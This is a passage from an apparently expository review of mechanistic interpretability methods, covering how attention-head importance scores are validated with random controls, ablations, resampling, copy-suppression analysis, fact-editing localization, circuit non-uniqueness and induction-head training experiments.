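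The number of draws limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the selected one, the usual estimate of the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

The lowest possible p-value is 0.001 with 1,000 draws, 0.048 with 20, and 0.5 with one.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show that comparing selected heads with a single random set can be misleading. They studied models that answer questions about images, and selected 12 sets of 100 heads by how much the heads attended to the relevant part of the image. One test forced the heads to attend to a chosen part and measured whether the answer followed. Random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84 on this test, and none of the 12 selected sets was clearly better than the random sets matched to it. Two earlier studies had each relied on one random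 set.

A second test of the same heads gave a different result. When Kadir and Sonntag stopped the heads from attending to the image at all, two of the selected sets did more damage than any of 250 random sets, by 17 to 19 standard deviations. The model evidently needs those heads to answer, even though redirecting them works no better than redirecting random ones.

One random set of heads can be enough as a control when random sets all behave alike. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated its random ablations with eight more seeds, and in OLMo 1B the results stayed within about one percentage point. In Pythia 1B, however, a surprising result from the original random set depended mainly on which heads had been picked. The paper recommends at least five draws whenever a random control has a large effect or one in an unexpected direction.

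Controls can also match the selected heads on more than layer. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by attention, ablated the top 32 individually on one set of prompts and kept eight. It paired each of the eight with a control head from the same layer that shared its keys and values and resembled it in attention and output size. On 256 new prompts, removing the selected heads did much more damage than removing the controls. The study chose the controls without looking at the effect of removing them, so it could not favor heads already known to be harmless.

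### Is the effect specific to the task?

Three of Huang's five heads are in the first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. A first-layer head cannot be a standard induction head, which relies on a head in an earlier layer. So a head can have a high importance score on a copying task without being an induction head, even though the task seems suited to induction heads. Early heads feed into every later layer, so removing one may simply damage the model's handling of text in general.

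To test for this, Huang subtracted each head's effect on the additions from its effect on the word lists. The average difference was 0.139 nats, so about two-thirds of the 0.412 nats also appeared on the additions, which involve no copying. About 8 per cent of random sets had a difference at least as large. Huang had decided in advance to repeat the experiment once with 500 examples per task. In the repeat, the selected heads still had a larger effect on the word lists than random heads did, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, and 27 per cent of random sets had a difference at least as large.

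The heads in GPT-2 small failed this test, but those in DistilGPT2 passed it, with a difference of 0.492 nats that none of 1,000 random sets matched.

The additions are an imperfect control, though, because GPT-2 small gave the right sum a typical probability of about 1 in 1,700. A change of 0.27 nats at such a low probability may have little to do with arithmetic. A task the model can do would make a better comparison.

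### Subtracting the score from a neutral event

Saha Roy looked for generic effects within a single task. Qwen3-14B writes a diagnosis code one token at a time, and the first letter indicates a broad area of medicine. A head's importance $I(h)$ is how much removing the head reduces the model's preference for the letter it wrote over the other possible letters. Saha Roy then repeated this measurement at random points in the model's written reasoning, where it was not writing a code, and treated a random letter as the model's choice.

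No head should matter for a choice that the model isn't making. Yet 309 of the 1,600 heads had a significant positive effect at these neutral points and 282 had a significant negative one, even after a correction for testing so many heads. Some heads shift the scores of letters wherever they act. Saha Roy therefore ranked heads by

$$I_c(h) = I(h) - I_{\text{neutral}}(h).$$

When half of the neutral points served as the test and the other half as the baseline, no head was significant.

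In this case the correction did not change the ranks of the ten heads with the highest raw scores. It matters more for claims about how many heads take part. Even after the subtraction, 429 heads had a statistically significant positive effect on the first letter, but most of these effects were tiny, so significance alone is a poor way to decide which heads belong to a mechanism.

Subtraction also works only when the effect is the same size everywhere. Suppose removing a head shrinks every preference by 5 per cent. Where the model's preference for its letter is 6 nats, the head scores 0.30. At a neutral point where the preference for the random letter is −5 nats, it scores −0.25. Subtracting the second score from the first gives 0.55, so the correction makes a generic head look more specific. The typical preferences in the study were close to these, at 6.02 and −4.95 nats.

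The ranking therefore needs a separate test, which Saha Roy provides. Removing the top eight heads eliminated 62 per cent of the preference for the first letter in a typical summary. Inserting their outputs while the model was coding another patient's summary restored 67 per cent of that preference. Random sets of eight heads had almost no effect in either test.

A more drastic control is to run the whole scoring procedure on an untrained network and see whether it still reports a mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found responses to social scenes in a dead fish.

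### Does the replacement put the model in an unnatural state?

Huang sets heads' outputs to zero and acknowledges that part of the effect may come from the replacement itself, a problem Li and Janson call spoofing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) therefore treats a large effect from zeroing as evidence only that the model needs the head when the alternative is removing it completely. Replacing outputs with their averages disrupts the model less, but in that study it often failed to distinguish between groups of heads.

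Replacing part of a model's state with a realistic value can also make the whole state unrealistic. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the model's natural states all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two of them. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so is not a natural state. Patching in a head's output from another prompt combines two natural states in much the same way.

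This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But the unnatural state can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and that pathway may happen to produce the behaviour the researcher predicted. The experiment then appears to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary use. Grant and colleagues demonstrate this in artificial examples, which show that it can happen but not how often. A practical precaution is to repeat the test with another replacement. *ObserverBench* did this, and its selected heads outranked the controls whether the replacement was an average or zero.

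### Would another sample, wording or training run select the same heads?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) examined scores for connections between components. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean. For estimates from attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

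They then selected circuits with integrated gradients on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. To measure the overlap between two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, as Chowdhary and colleagues did for sets of heads. This is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size share 72 per cent of their connections. With newly generated or paraphrased prompts, the index was about 0.8, or 89 per cent shared. Oddly, rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling them did. Resampling leaves out about a third of the original prompts and repeats others, so smaller effective samples may explain part of the difference.

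Choices that papers rarely discuss can matter even more. On a task about choosing a later year, Méloux and colleagues switched from summing scores to taking their median in a version of Llama-3.2-1B. The circuit's overlap with a common reference fell from 0.57 to 0.09, even though both circuits disagreed with the full model on 20 per cent of prompts. They recommend reporting the average overlap over at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

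Some of this instability comes from the estimator. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed integrated gradients so that each gradient is weighted by how much the activation changes at that step. The circuits from different samples then overlapped at least as much as before.

Their method did not remove the effect of wording. On a subject-verb agreement task, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common between groups. An average over all the templates would describe a circuit that the model may not use for any of them. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for this task, which may be one reason their figure for paraphrasing looks better.

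Scores for whole heads can be steadier. Saha Roy split the patients into random halves 200 times, and the rankings from the two halves typically shared seven or eight of their top eight heads. Huang's ranking was equally repeatable, but the claim that the heads were specific to copying still failed.

When selection involves random training, as with the learned gates of Nam and colleagues, researchers should also repeat it with new seeds. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) did so for several image encoders. In one encoder, the overlap between two runs fell to 0.25 in the deepest layer, and intervening on that encoder's selected heads had no effect.

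A claim about language models in general needs evidence from separately trained models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small models repeatedly from different random starting weights and matched each head to the most similar one in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of attention patterns was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Unstable heads tended to matter more in later layers than in early ones, though the correlations were weak. Training with weight decay, which keeps weights small, made heads more stable in the deeper models with almost no loss in performance.

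Models may all learn the same operation but carry it out in different locations. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token appeared after about 2 billion training tokens in Pythia models trained from different random seeds, but their locations varied between models.

### A checklist

Huang ranks claims from weakest to strongest: (1) a correlation, (2) information that one can read out of a component, (3) an effect of intervening, (4) a contribution specific to the task, and (5) a role in a mechanism. The GPT-2 result reaches level 3. The checks below support claims up to level 4, and each assumes that the score has passed the checks before it.

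| Check | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Test the ablation code, and repeat a run with nothing changed | The score belongs to this head and exceeds numerical noise |
| Use log-probability or another graded measure | Removing the head does, or does not, change the model's confidence in the answer |
| Select on one set of prompts, measure on another, and compare with many matched random sets | These heads matter more than similar heads in this model |
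| Repeat with a different replacement value | The effect is unlikely to come only from one unnatural input |
| Resample and reword the prompts | The selection does not depend on one sample or template |
| Subtract neutral events, and add a control task that the model can do | The heads contribute specifically to this decision or task |
| Repeat in separately trained models | Models of this kind tend to develop such heads |

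## What does a high score leave unknown about the mechanism?

Suppose that a head's score has passed every one of these checks. Huang's highest level, a role in a mechanism, is still open, and it covers two claims that need different evidence. Altogether a researcher might make four claims about a component:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| It matters | Removing it changes the model's output |
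| It matters for this task in particular | Removing it changes other tasks much less |
| It performs a stated computation | Its weights and its behaviour on new text fit a description precise enough to be wrong |
| That computation explains the behaviour | The behaviour survives when the researcher deletes everything the component does except the stated computation |

An importance score can support the first claim and, with a control task, the second. An operation score begins to support the third. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites growing calls for claims in this field to be falsifiable. The third claim is the hardest to make falsifiable, because a vague description such as "tracks names" fits almost any result.

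### One head worked out in detail

Researchers have taken very few components through all four steps. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, did so for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. (Numbering starts at zero, so this is the eighth head in the eleventh of 12 layers.)

On the indirect-object task, the head directly lowers the right answer's logit, so direct logit attribution gives it a negative score. Someone pruning by signed importance on that task would probably delete it early. But on ordinary web text, replacing the head's output with its average raised the model's loss, so the head helps on the whole. About half of the benefit came from the 5 per cent of predictions that it affected most.

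The head suppresses more than names. On repeated random tokens, it suppresses the token that an induction head would promote, and it ranked above all other heads at both this and suppressing names. McDougall and colleagues conclude that a component can look as if it runs an algorithm for one task when it is doing something more general. Their finding may also account for the heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores that Olsson and colleagues left unexplained.

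The general behaviour is copy suppression. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict that "love" comes next, because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

This description makes predictions about the head's weights. Let $e_t$ be the vector for token $t$ after the first FFN, and $u_w$ the column for token $w$ in the final matrix. If the head attends only to $t$, it changes the logit of $w$ by

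$$u_w^{\top} W_{OV}\, e_t,$$

where $W_{OV}$ combines the value and output matrices. The change should be most negative when $w$ is $t$ itself. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most, out of about 50,000. Similarly, the match between a query that carries the prediction $w$ and a key from $t$ is

$$u_w^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_t,$$

which should be largest when $w$ and $t$ are the same. It was for 95.7 per cent of tokens. There is a duller explanation for the second result, since GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, and the head might simply match similar vectors. But when the researchers put input vectors on both sides, the match was much weaker.

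Among sampled predictions on real text, taken from the 5 per cent that removing the head damaged most, 80 per cent met three conditions: the model was already predicting a token from the context, the head attended strongly to that token, and the head lowered that token's logit.

To test the fourth claim, the researchers deleted everything the head does apart from copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. They then compared this with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

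$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{only copy suppression kept})}{D(\text{head removed})}.$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions move from the intact model's. The share was 76.9 per cent over all the text and 88.1 per cent in the 1 per cent of predictions where the head mattered most. Most of the shortfall came from restricting what the head writes. Restricting only where it reads gave a share of 95.2 per cent.

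That leaves almost a quarter of the direct effect unexplained. Scherlis's test left about the same share unexplained for an induction head in a much smaller model. The account also leaves out exactly when the head acts and how strongly. It is unclear why training produces such heads. One suggestion is that they restrain overconfidence, because the direct effect of head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more so.

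Explaining head 10.7 also does not by itself explain the indirect-object task, where other heads supply the name. Copy suppression explains part of the self-repair in that task. When the researchers removed the three name movers, head 10.7 and a similar head had less to suppress, and these two accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

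*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the expectation that if a score correctly identifies where a model stores a fact, that is the best place to change it. The test used 652 facts known to GPT-J. The importance score was causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt, restores the original FFN outputs in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. The paper then used ROME, which alters one FFN's second matrix, to make the model give a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

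The correlation between a fact's tracing score and the success of editing that fact was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and about zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left far more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

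One suggestion is that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit elsewhere can override what those layers contribute, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. On this view, tracing correctly measures where the information is during a run but does not show where to intervene.

Later work has mostly confirmed the result but complicated the explanation. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that reached the same conclusion in more models, but its own method chooses layers by gradients instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) suggests that tracing is too unstable to pick out a single layer. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, tracing picked layers 16, 12 and 20 for three wordings of the prompt. A score this unstable could hardly predict anything about individual facts, even if the underlying idea were sound.

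Tracing results can predict editing success better when averaged over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing success layer by layer in two models that do not generate text strictly from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked across a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated. In both models, tracing agreed closely with gradients and with ablation, so a better localization method would probably not have removed the mismatch in Dream.

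*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), the most direct reply to Hase and colleagues, argues that localization methods differ in what they find. Methods based on the output tend to select components that extract a fact and put it into the required format. After those components are edited, a prompt in another format can still bring the fact out by another route, and a little retraining can restore the original route. Edits to the components that supply the fact were more robust. A researcher editing a model therefore has to know what a component does with the fact, which an importance score alone cannot establish.

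### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a complete circuit that reproduces a behaviour may be one of many that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The team found 85 circuits in this network that each gave the right answer on every test input.

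They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 0.7. Either interpretation is acceptable if the later neurons can be interpreted consistently with it. On average, each of the 85 circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations.

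The count of circuits overstates the disagreement somewhat, because a circuit with a harmless extra neuron counts as a new one. But the problem got worse in larger networks, with the median number of interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, with no clear further reduction beyond four tasks. Méloux and colleagues point out that their networks are nothing like a language model, and that someone who only wants to predict or control behaviour may not need a unique explanation.

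Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2 small. They trained on-off switches for the model's connections to find one circuit for the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4 per cent of the model's total. Both favoured the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 4.1 per cent. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

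The same circuits look much more alike when compared by their heads and FFNs, with a Jaccard index of 64.2 per cent. However, each circuit used around 70 per cent of all components, and random sets of that size would reach about 54 per cent. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether importance scores for whole heads are unique. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most circuit studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component when they test it, and that few check whether differences between circuits affect what they do or merely reflect the extraction method.

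The number of circuits that qualify also depends on the researcher's criteria. Chen and colleagues mostly required that the right name be more probable than the wrong one. With another search method and a similar requirement, the least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06. When circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest index was 0.34. Chen and colleagues think this stricter requirement only makes the method look stable, because it retains connections unrelated to the task. The higher similarity could equally be a reason to use stricter criteria, and it fits the finding that extra tasks reduced the number of explanations for small networks.

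They also give a counting argument for why alternatives should exist. A model with $E$ connections has $\binom{E}{s}$ possible circuits of size $s$, which for the first circuit above is a number with more than 2,000 digits. Assume that each connection adds at most $B$ to any output and that differences smaller than $\delta$ don't matter. Then $D$ outputs can take at most

$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

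distinguishable patterns. If there are more circuits than patterns, at least two circuits must behave almost identically. This guarantees only that the two agree with each other. Their agreement with the full model is an assumption of the theorem. $K$ also grows exponentially with the number of outputs, so the argument is weakest when a circuit has to match many probabilities on many prompts.

The smallest circuit they found involves head 10.7 and has three connections: from the input to the first FFN, from there to the head's values, and from the head to the output. With everything else set to zero, the circuit chose the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. This is strange because the head normally lowers the right name's score. A likely reason is that the isolated head has no information about where to attend, so it spreads its attention evenly and lowers each name's score according to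 how often the name occurs. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", it lowers the score for "John" twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" comes out ahead. In the intact model, the head attends to "Mary" because other heads are predicting it, and lowers its score.

If that is right, the circuit solves the task by a method the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits, unlike backups, are active in normal operation, but a test with the rest of the model switched off can't show that they are.

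None of the three connections was necessary on its own, either. Cutting any one of them in the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. This drop is hard to explain because two of the connections lead into and out of the same head, so one would expect cutting both to do little more than cutting one.

A component's output can favor the answer even if the answer doesn't depend on that component. For example, when the name movers in GPT-2 are removed, other heads largely compensate. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, similarly found causally redundant components in a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. An accurate description of what such a component does would still not explain how the model gets the sum right.

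### Are heads the right unit?

The third and fourth claims depend on each head doing only one thing. Some heads clearly do several. For example, one head in Olsson and colleagues' largest model both matched repeated tokens and found the next word of a translation. A single computation may also be spread over many heads, in which case each could have a modest score and none would make sense alone.

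Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, divide up the model's weights without regard to the boundaries between heads. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

$$W = \Delta + \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of output. A second network learns to predict, for every token, how much each piece is needed, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training keeps these numbers as low as possible while requiring that the model's output stay nearly the same when each piece is scaled by any factor between $g_c$ and 1. There are too many combinations of factors to test them all, so the method tries random ones and also searches for the one that changes the output most.

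That search catches errors that a simpler ablation would miss. If one piece adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all supposedly unneeded pieces together would wrongly rule out both. The search would remove only one of them and expose the error. Its result can still be ambiguous, because when either of two pieces is enough, the method could mark either one as needed.

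Braun and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. They found interpretable attention computations that span several heads. For a given number of active pieces, the decomposition reproduced the model's output better than transcoders, an established alternative that approximates layers with simpler functions. Its pieces were about as easy to interpret. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons, and the edit had the effect they expected.

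This is good evidence that heads are not the natural unit in that model. No one knows whether the method works at the scale of OPT-66B, and it requires a long optimization before anyone can score a piece. Braun and colleagues are not confident that they chose the best penalty for keeping the pieces simple, and another might divide the same weights differently.

### Do findings carry over to other designs?

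What counts as a head has also changed. In OPT and GPT-2, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads in each layer but only four key-value heads, each shared by seven query heads.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Qwen2.5 models with three Pythia models, which use standard attention. Venkatesh measured how many heads one has to remove, starting with the most damaging, to destroy 80 per cent of performance. The tasks were the indirect-object task, repeated random tokens, and facts that every model in the family could recall.

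| Model | Indirect object | Repeated tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(Pythia-160M could not do the repeated-token task in the first place. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts, the paper gives 1 in its table but eight in its text.)

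Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits, which would make many current models easier to study than their size suggests. The difference between the two families is large, but the experiment does not show that the attention design causes it. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The factual prompts differed too, with plain sentences for Pythia and questions for Qwen. Separating these factors would require comparing models trained in the same way, with and without shared keys and values.

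Part of the effect may also come from how removals are counted. Removing one key-value head in Qwen2.5-7B disrupts seven query heads at once, so it is not equivalent to one removal in Pythia. The choice of facts mattered too. When Pythia-6.9B was tested on all the facts it could recall, the number fell from 93 to 4.

It is also unclear what the single Qwen heads do. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Removing one key-value head there cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's factual accuracy to 1.7 per cent. Huang's experiments in GPT-2 showed that a first-layer head can easily look specific to a task when it is not. The controls Venkatesh describes removed heads in other layers, so they do not rule out that removing a first-layer head damages the model generally. A better control would remove another key-value head from the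 first layer and test unrelated tasks. The result supports the claim that these heads matter, but does not yet show that they are the circuit for recalling facts.

### Why use coarse scores at all?

The main argument for coarse scores is that they take less work than detailed explanations. Five researchers needed a full paper to explain about three-quarters of the direct effect of one head, 10.7. That head had drawn interest because earlier studies of narrow tasks had found heads that consistently favoured the wrong answer. A gradient estimate scores every head in a model at once, including heads that nobody had a reason to examine.

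Rough localization can also be useful where precise localization fails. Causal tracing did not help Hase and colleagues choose a layer for individual facts, but they credit it with revealing the role of FFNs in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject. ROME works better on average when it targets that token rather than another. Chen and colleagues likewise consider the circuits found by existing methods causally relevant, though not unique.

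Automation may reduce the work of explaining what each component does. Khan and colleagues gave language-model agents 84 small transformers whose circuits and component roles were known, and asked them to propose and test an explanation for each component. The best agent chose the right one of five broad roles for 79 per cent of components. Detailed descriptions were harder, and the highest average score was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger agents usually began with a reasonable hypothesis but failed later because their test plans were incomplete, their code broke or they left questions unresolved. In the Llama arithmetic circuit, the better of two agents explained eight of the ten components correctly. All of these agents started from a circuit that somebody had already located.

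## Can the scores guide pre-training?

Bansal and colleagues thought that their results pointed to a way of training better models. Induction heads form during ordinary training, although nothing in the training objective asks for them. By adding objectives for prefix matching and copying, they suggested, one might get more induction heads, and stronger ones. They did not specify an objective, but the simplest would subtract a multiple of the prefix-matching score from the usual loss:

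$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} - \lambda\,\text{PM}.$$

Attention weights change smoothly with the model's parameters, so gradient descent could raise this score directly.

It is less clear that a higher score would help. In OPT-66B, the heads that tasks depended on also tended to have high prefix-matching scores, but this compares heads within one finished model and doesn't show that a model with more such heads would do better. Ablation has a similar limit. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a finished model shows that the model depends on it at that stage, not that the ability developed because the head formed. Testing that requires changing how the heads form. The two main experiments of this kind changed the training data but not the objective, which is easier and tests much the same idea.

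### Copied snippets at equal compute

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying snippets into ordinary training text, a method they call Bi-Induct. Each snippet consists of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. To control for direction, they trained a second set of models with snippets that repeated the tokens in reverse order ("k p r t, t r p k"), and a third set with a random mixture of both kinds.

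The snippets were most frequent at the start of training and became steadily rarer. Before each natural text, the program inserted a snippet with probability

$$m(t) = 0.5\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right),$$

where $t$ is the number of natural tokens seen so far and $T$ is the total budget. Over a whole run this averages one snippet for every four texts.

Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter and three random seeds. Models of the same size had the same number of updates and the same sequence length, so the snippets replaced natural text. They scored the heads on random sequences of 500 tokens, repeated once. These sequences were far longer than the snippets, so a model was less likely to score well just because the test resembled its training data.

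At the two smaller sizes, the snippets had roughly the intended effect. Strong induction heads were about three layers closer to the input at 0.13 billion parameters and two layers closer at 0.5 billion. Sabry and Belz compared positions in the finished networks and did not follow the heads through training. They also picked the best head in each layer and counted how many of these had a positive induction score. The smallest models had five with mixed snippets and three without, and the middle size had eight with mixed snippets and seven without.

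At 1 billion parameters the effect reversed. The model trained only on natural text had the earliest clear peaks, around layers 10 and 11. It also had 12 heads with positive scores, compared with six in the model trained on forward snippets. The increase in induction activity therefore held only for the smaller models, although Sabry and Belz describe it as reliable. Backward snippets produced almost no backward-copying heads at any size.

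The models' performance was as follows, with ranges covering the three kinds of snippet:

| Measure | Training text | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 14 benchmarks (%) | Natural only | 22.7 | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| | With snippets | 21.9–22.5 | 22.8–23.9 | 23.6–24.3 |
| Average over 19 function-style tasks (%) | Natural only | 5.3 | 9.6 | 20.0 |
| | With snippets | 3.8–5.2 | 7.8–10.4 | 14.7–15.2 |
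| Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | Natural only | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| | With snippets | 25.8–26.2 | 17.9–18.2 | 14.9 |

The benchmark averages hardly differ, but models this small score near chance or near zero on many of these tests, so the averages could not have differed much. The largest natural-text model got 27.7 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, and 49.8 per cent on Winogrande, where guessing gives 50. It solved 1.7 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. The similar averages are therefore little evidence of whether induction heads help.

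The function-style tasks, from Todd and colleagues' collection, are more informative. Each prompt has ten solved examples of a simple operation, such as capitalizing a word or naming the next item in a series. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model was clearly ahead. About four-fifths of its lead over the forward-snippet model came from five tasks: capitalizing a word, changing the case of its first letter in either direction, and picking the first item from a list of three or five. For lists of three, the natural-text model scored 69.4 per cent and the forward-snippet model 52.4 per cent, even though picking the first item is a copying task and the forward-snippet model had extra practice at copying.

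Sabry and Belz acknowledge that the loss of natural text may explain part of this. If each snippet took up its own training sequence, about one sequence in five was a snippet rather than natural text. In the smallest model, perplexity also rose with the number of snippets. It was about 24 when the program started with a snippet before a quarter of the texts, and between 31 and 33 when it started with one before every text.

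### Strengthening a mechanism and depending on it

Sabry and Belz distinguish between making a mechanism visible in a model and making the model depend on it. To measure dependence, they set the output of the most induction-like heads to zero and tested the function-style tasks again. They describe these as the top 2 per cent of heads in each layer, which at these sizes always rounds up to one head per layer. The control removed one random head per layer. For the models with 1 billion parameters:

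| Training text | Accuracy of the full model | Relative change without induction heads | Relative change without random heads | Accuracy left without induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 20.0% | −19.5% | −4.0% | 16.1% |
| Forward snippets | 15.2% | −14.5% | −2.6% | 13.0% |
| Backward snippets | 14.7% | −12.9% | +0.7% | 12.8% |
| Mixed snippets | 14.9% | −8.7% | −4.0% | 13.6% |

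The natural-text model lost the most. Sabry and Belz conclude that ordinary training concentrates induction in a few heads that the model needs, while the snippets create several heads that can replace one another.

That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The ablation removed 30 heads from each 30-layer model. Twelve of those removed from the natural-text model had positive induction scores, compared with six from the forward-snippet model, so the natural-text model may have lost more because it had more induction to lose. The size of the gap also depends on the control. When the effect of removing random heads is subtracted, the natural-text model lost 15.5 per cent and the backward-snippet model 13.6. At 0.5 billion parameters, the forward-snippet model lost more than the natural-text model on the same measure (14.1 per cent against 10.4).

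The last column of the table shows that even without its best induction heads, the natural-text model scored higher than any snippet model did with all its heads intact. At least part of its advantage therefore seems to come from something other than those heads, perhaps from having seen more real text.

The distinction is sound however one interprets these numbers, because a training change can raise an operation score without changing what the model uses for a task. But the goal of training is better performance, not greater dependence, and a model whose performance drops more under ablation may just have fewer backup heads. Dependence is useful evidence that an improvement came from the intended mechanism, but here performance did not improve.

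### Which training texts build an induction head?

Random tokens may be a poor way to teach induction. An alternative is to find natural texts that already teach it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* using influence functions, an established method for estimating how a trained model would change if one training sample counted for slightly more.

Suppose that training has found the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss, and one then gives a sample $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The minimum shifts by some small amount $\Delta\theta$. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum, which to a first approximation requires

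$$H\,\Delta\theta + \varepsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z) = 0,$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the average loss. The shift is therefore $\Delta\theta = -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$. If $f$ is a score for how well a head performs induction, $f$ changes by its own gradient times this shift. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence of the sample on the head:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_h} f^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_{\theta_h}\mathcal{L}(z).$$

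The subscript $\theta_h$ means that the calculation covers only the head's own query, key, value and output matrices. From right to left, the terms of the formula give the direction in which training on the sample moves those matrices, an adjustment for how much a move in that direction would raise the loss on the rest of the data, and the effect of the adjusted move on the score.

If a head has a single weight, its influence is easy to calculate. In this example, raising the weight increases the score at a rate of 2 and lowers the sample's loss at a rate of 0.3, and the curvature $H$ is 0.5. The influence is $-2 \times \frac{1}{0.5} \times (-0.3) = 1.2$, which is positive, so training more on this sample should strengthen the head. If the curvature were 5, other samples would pull the weight back more strongly, and the influence would be 0.12.

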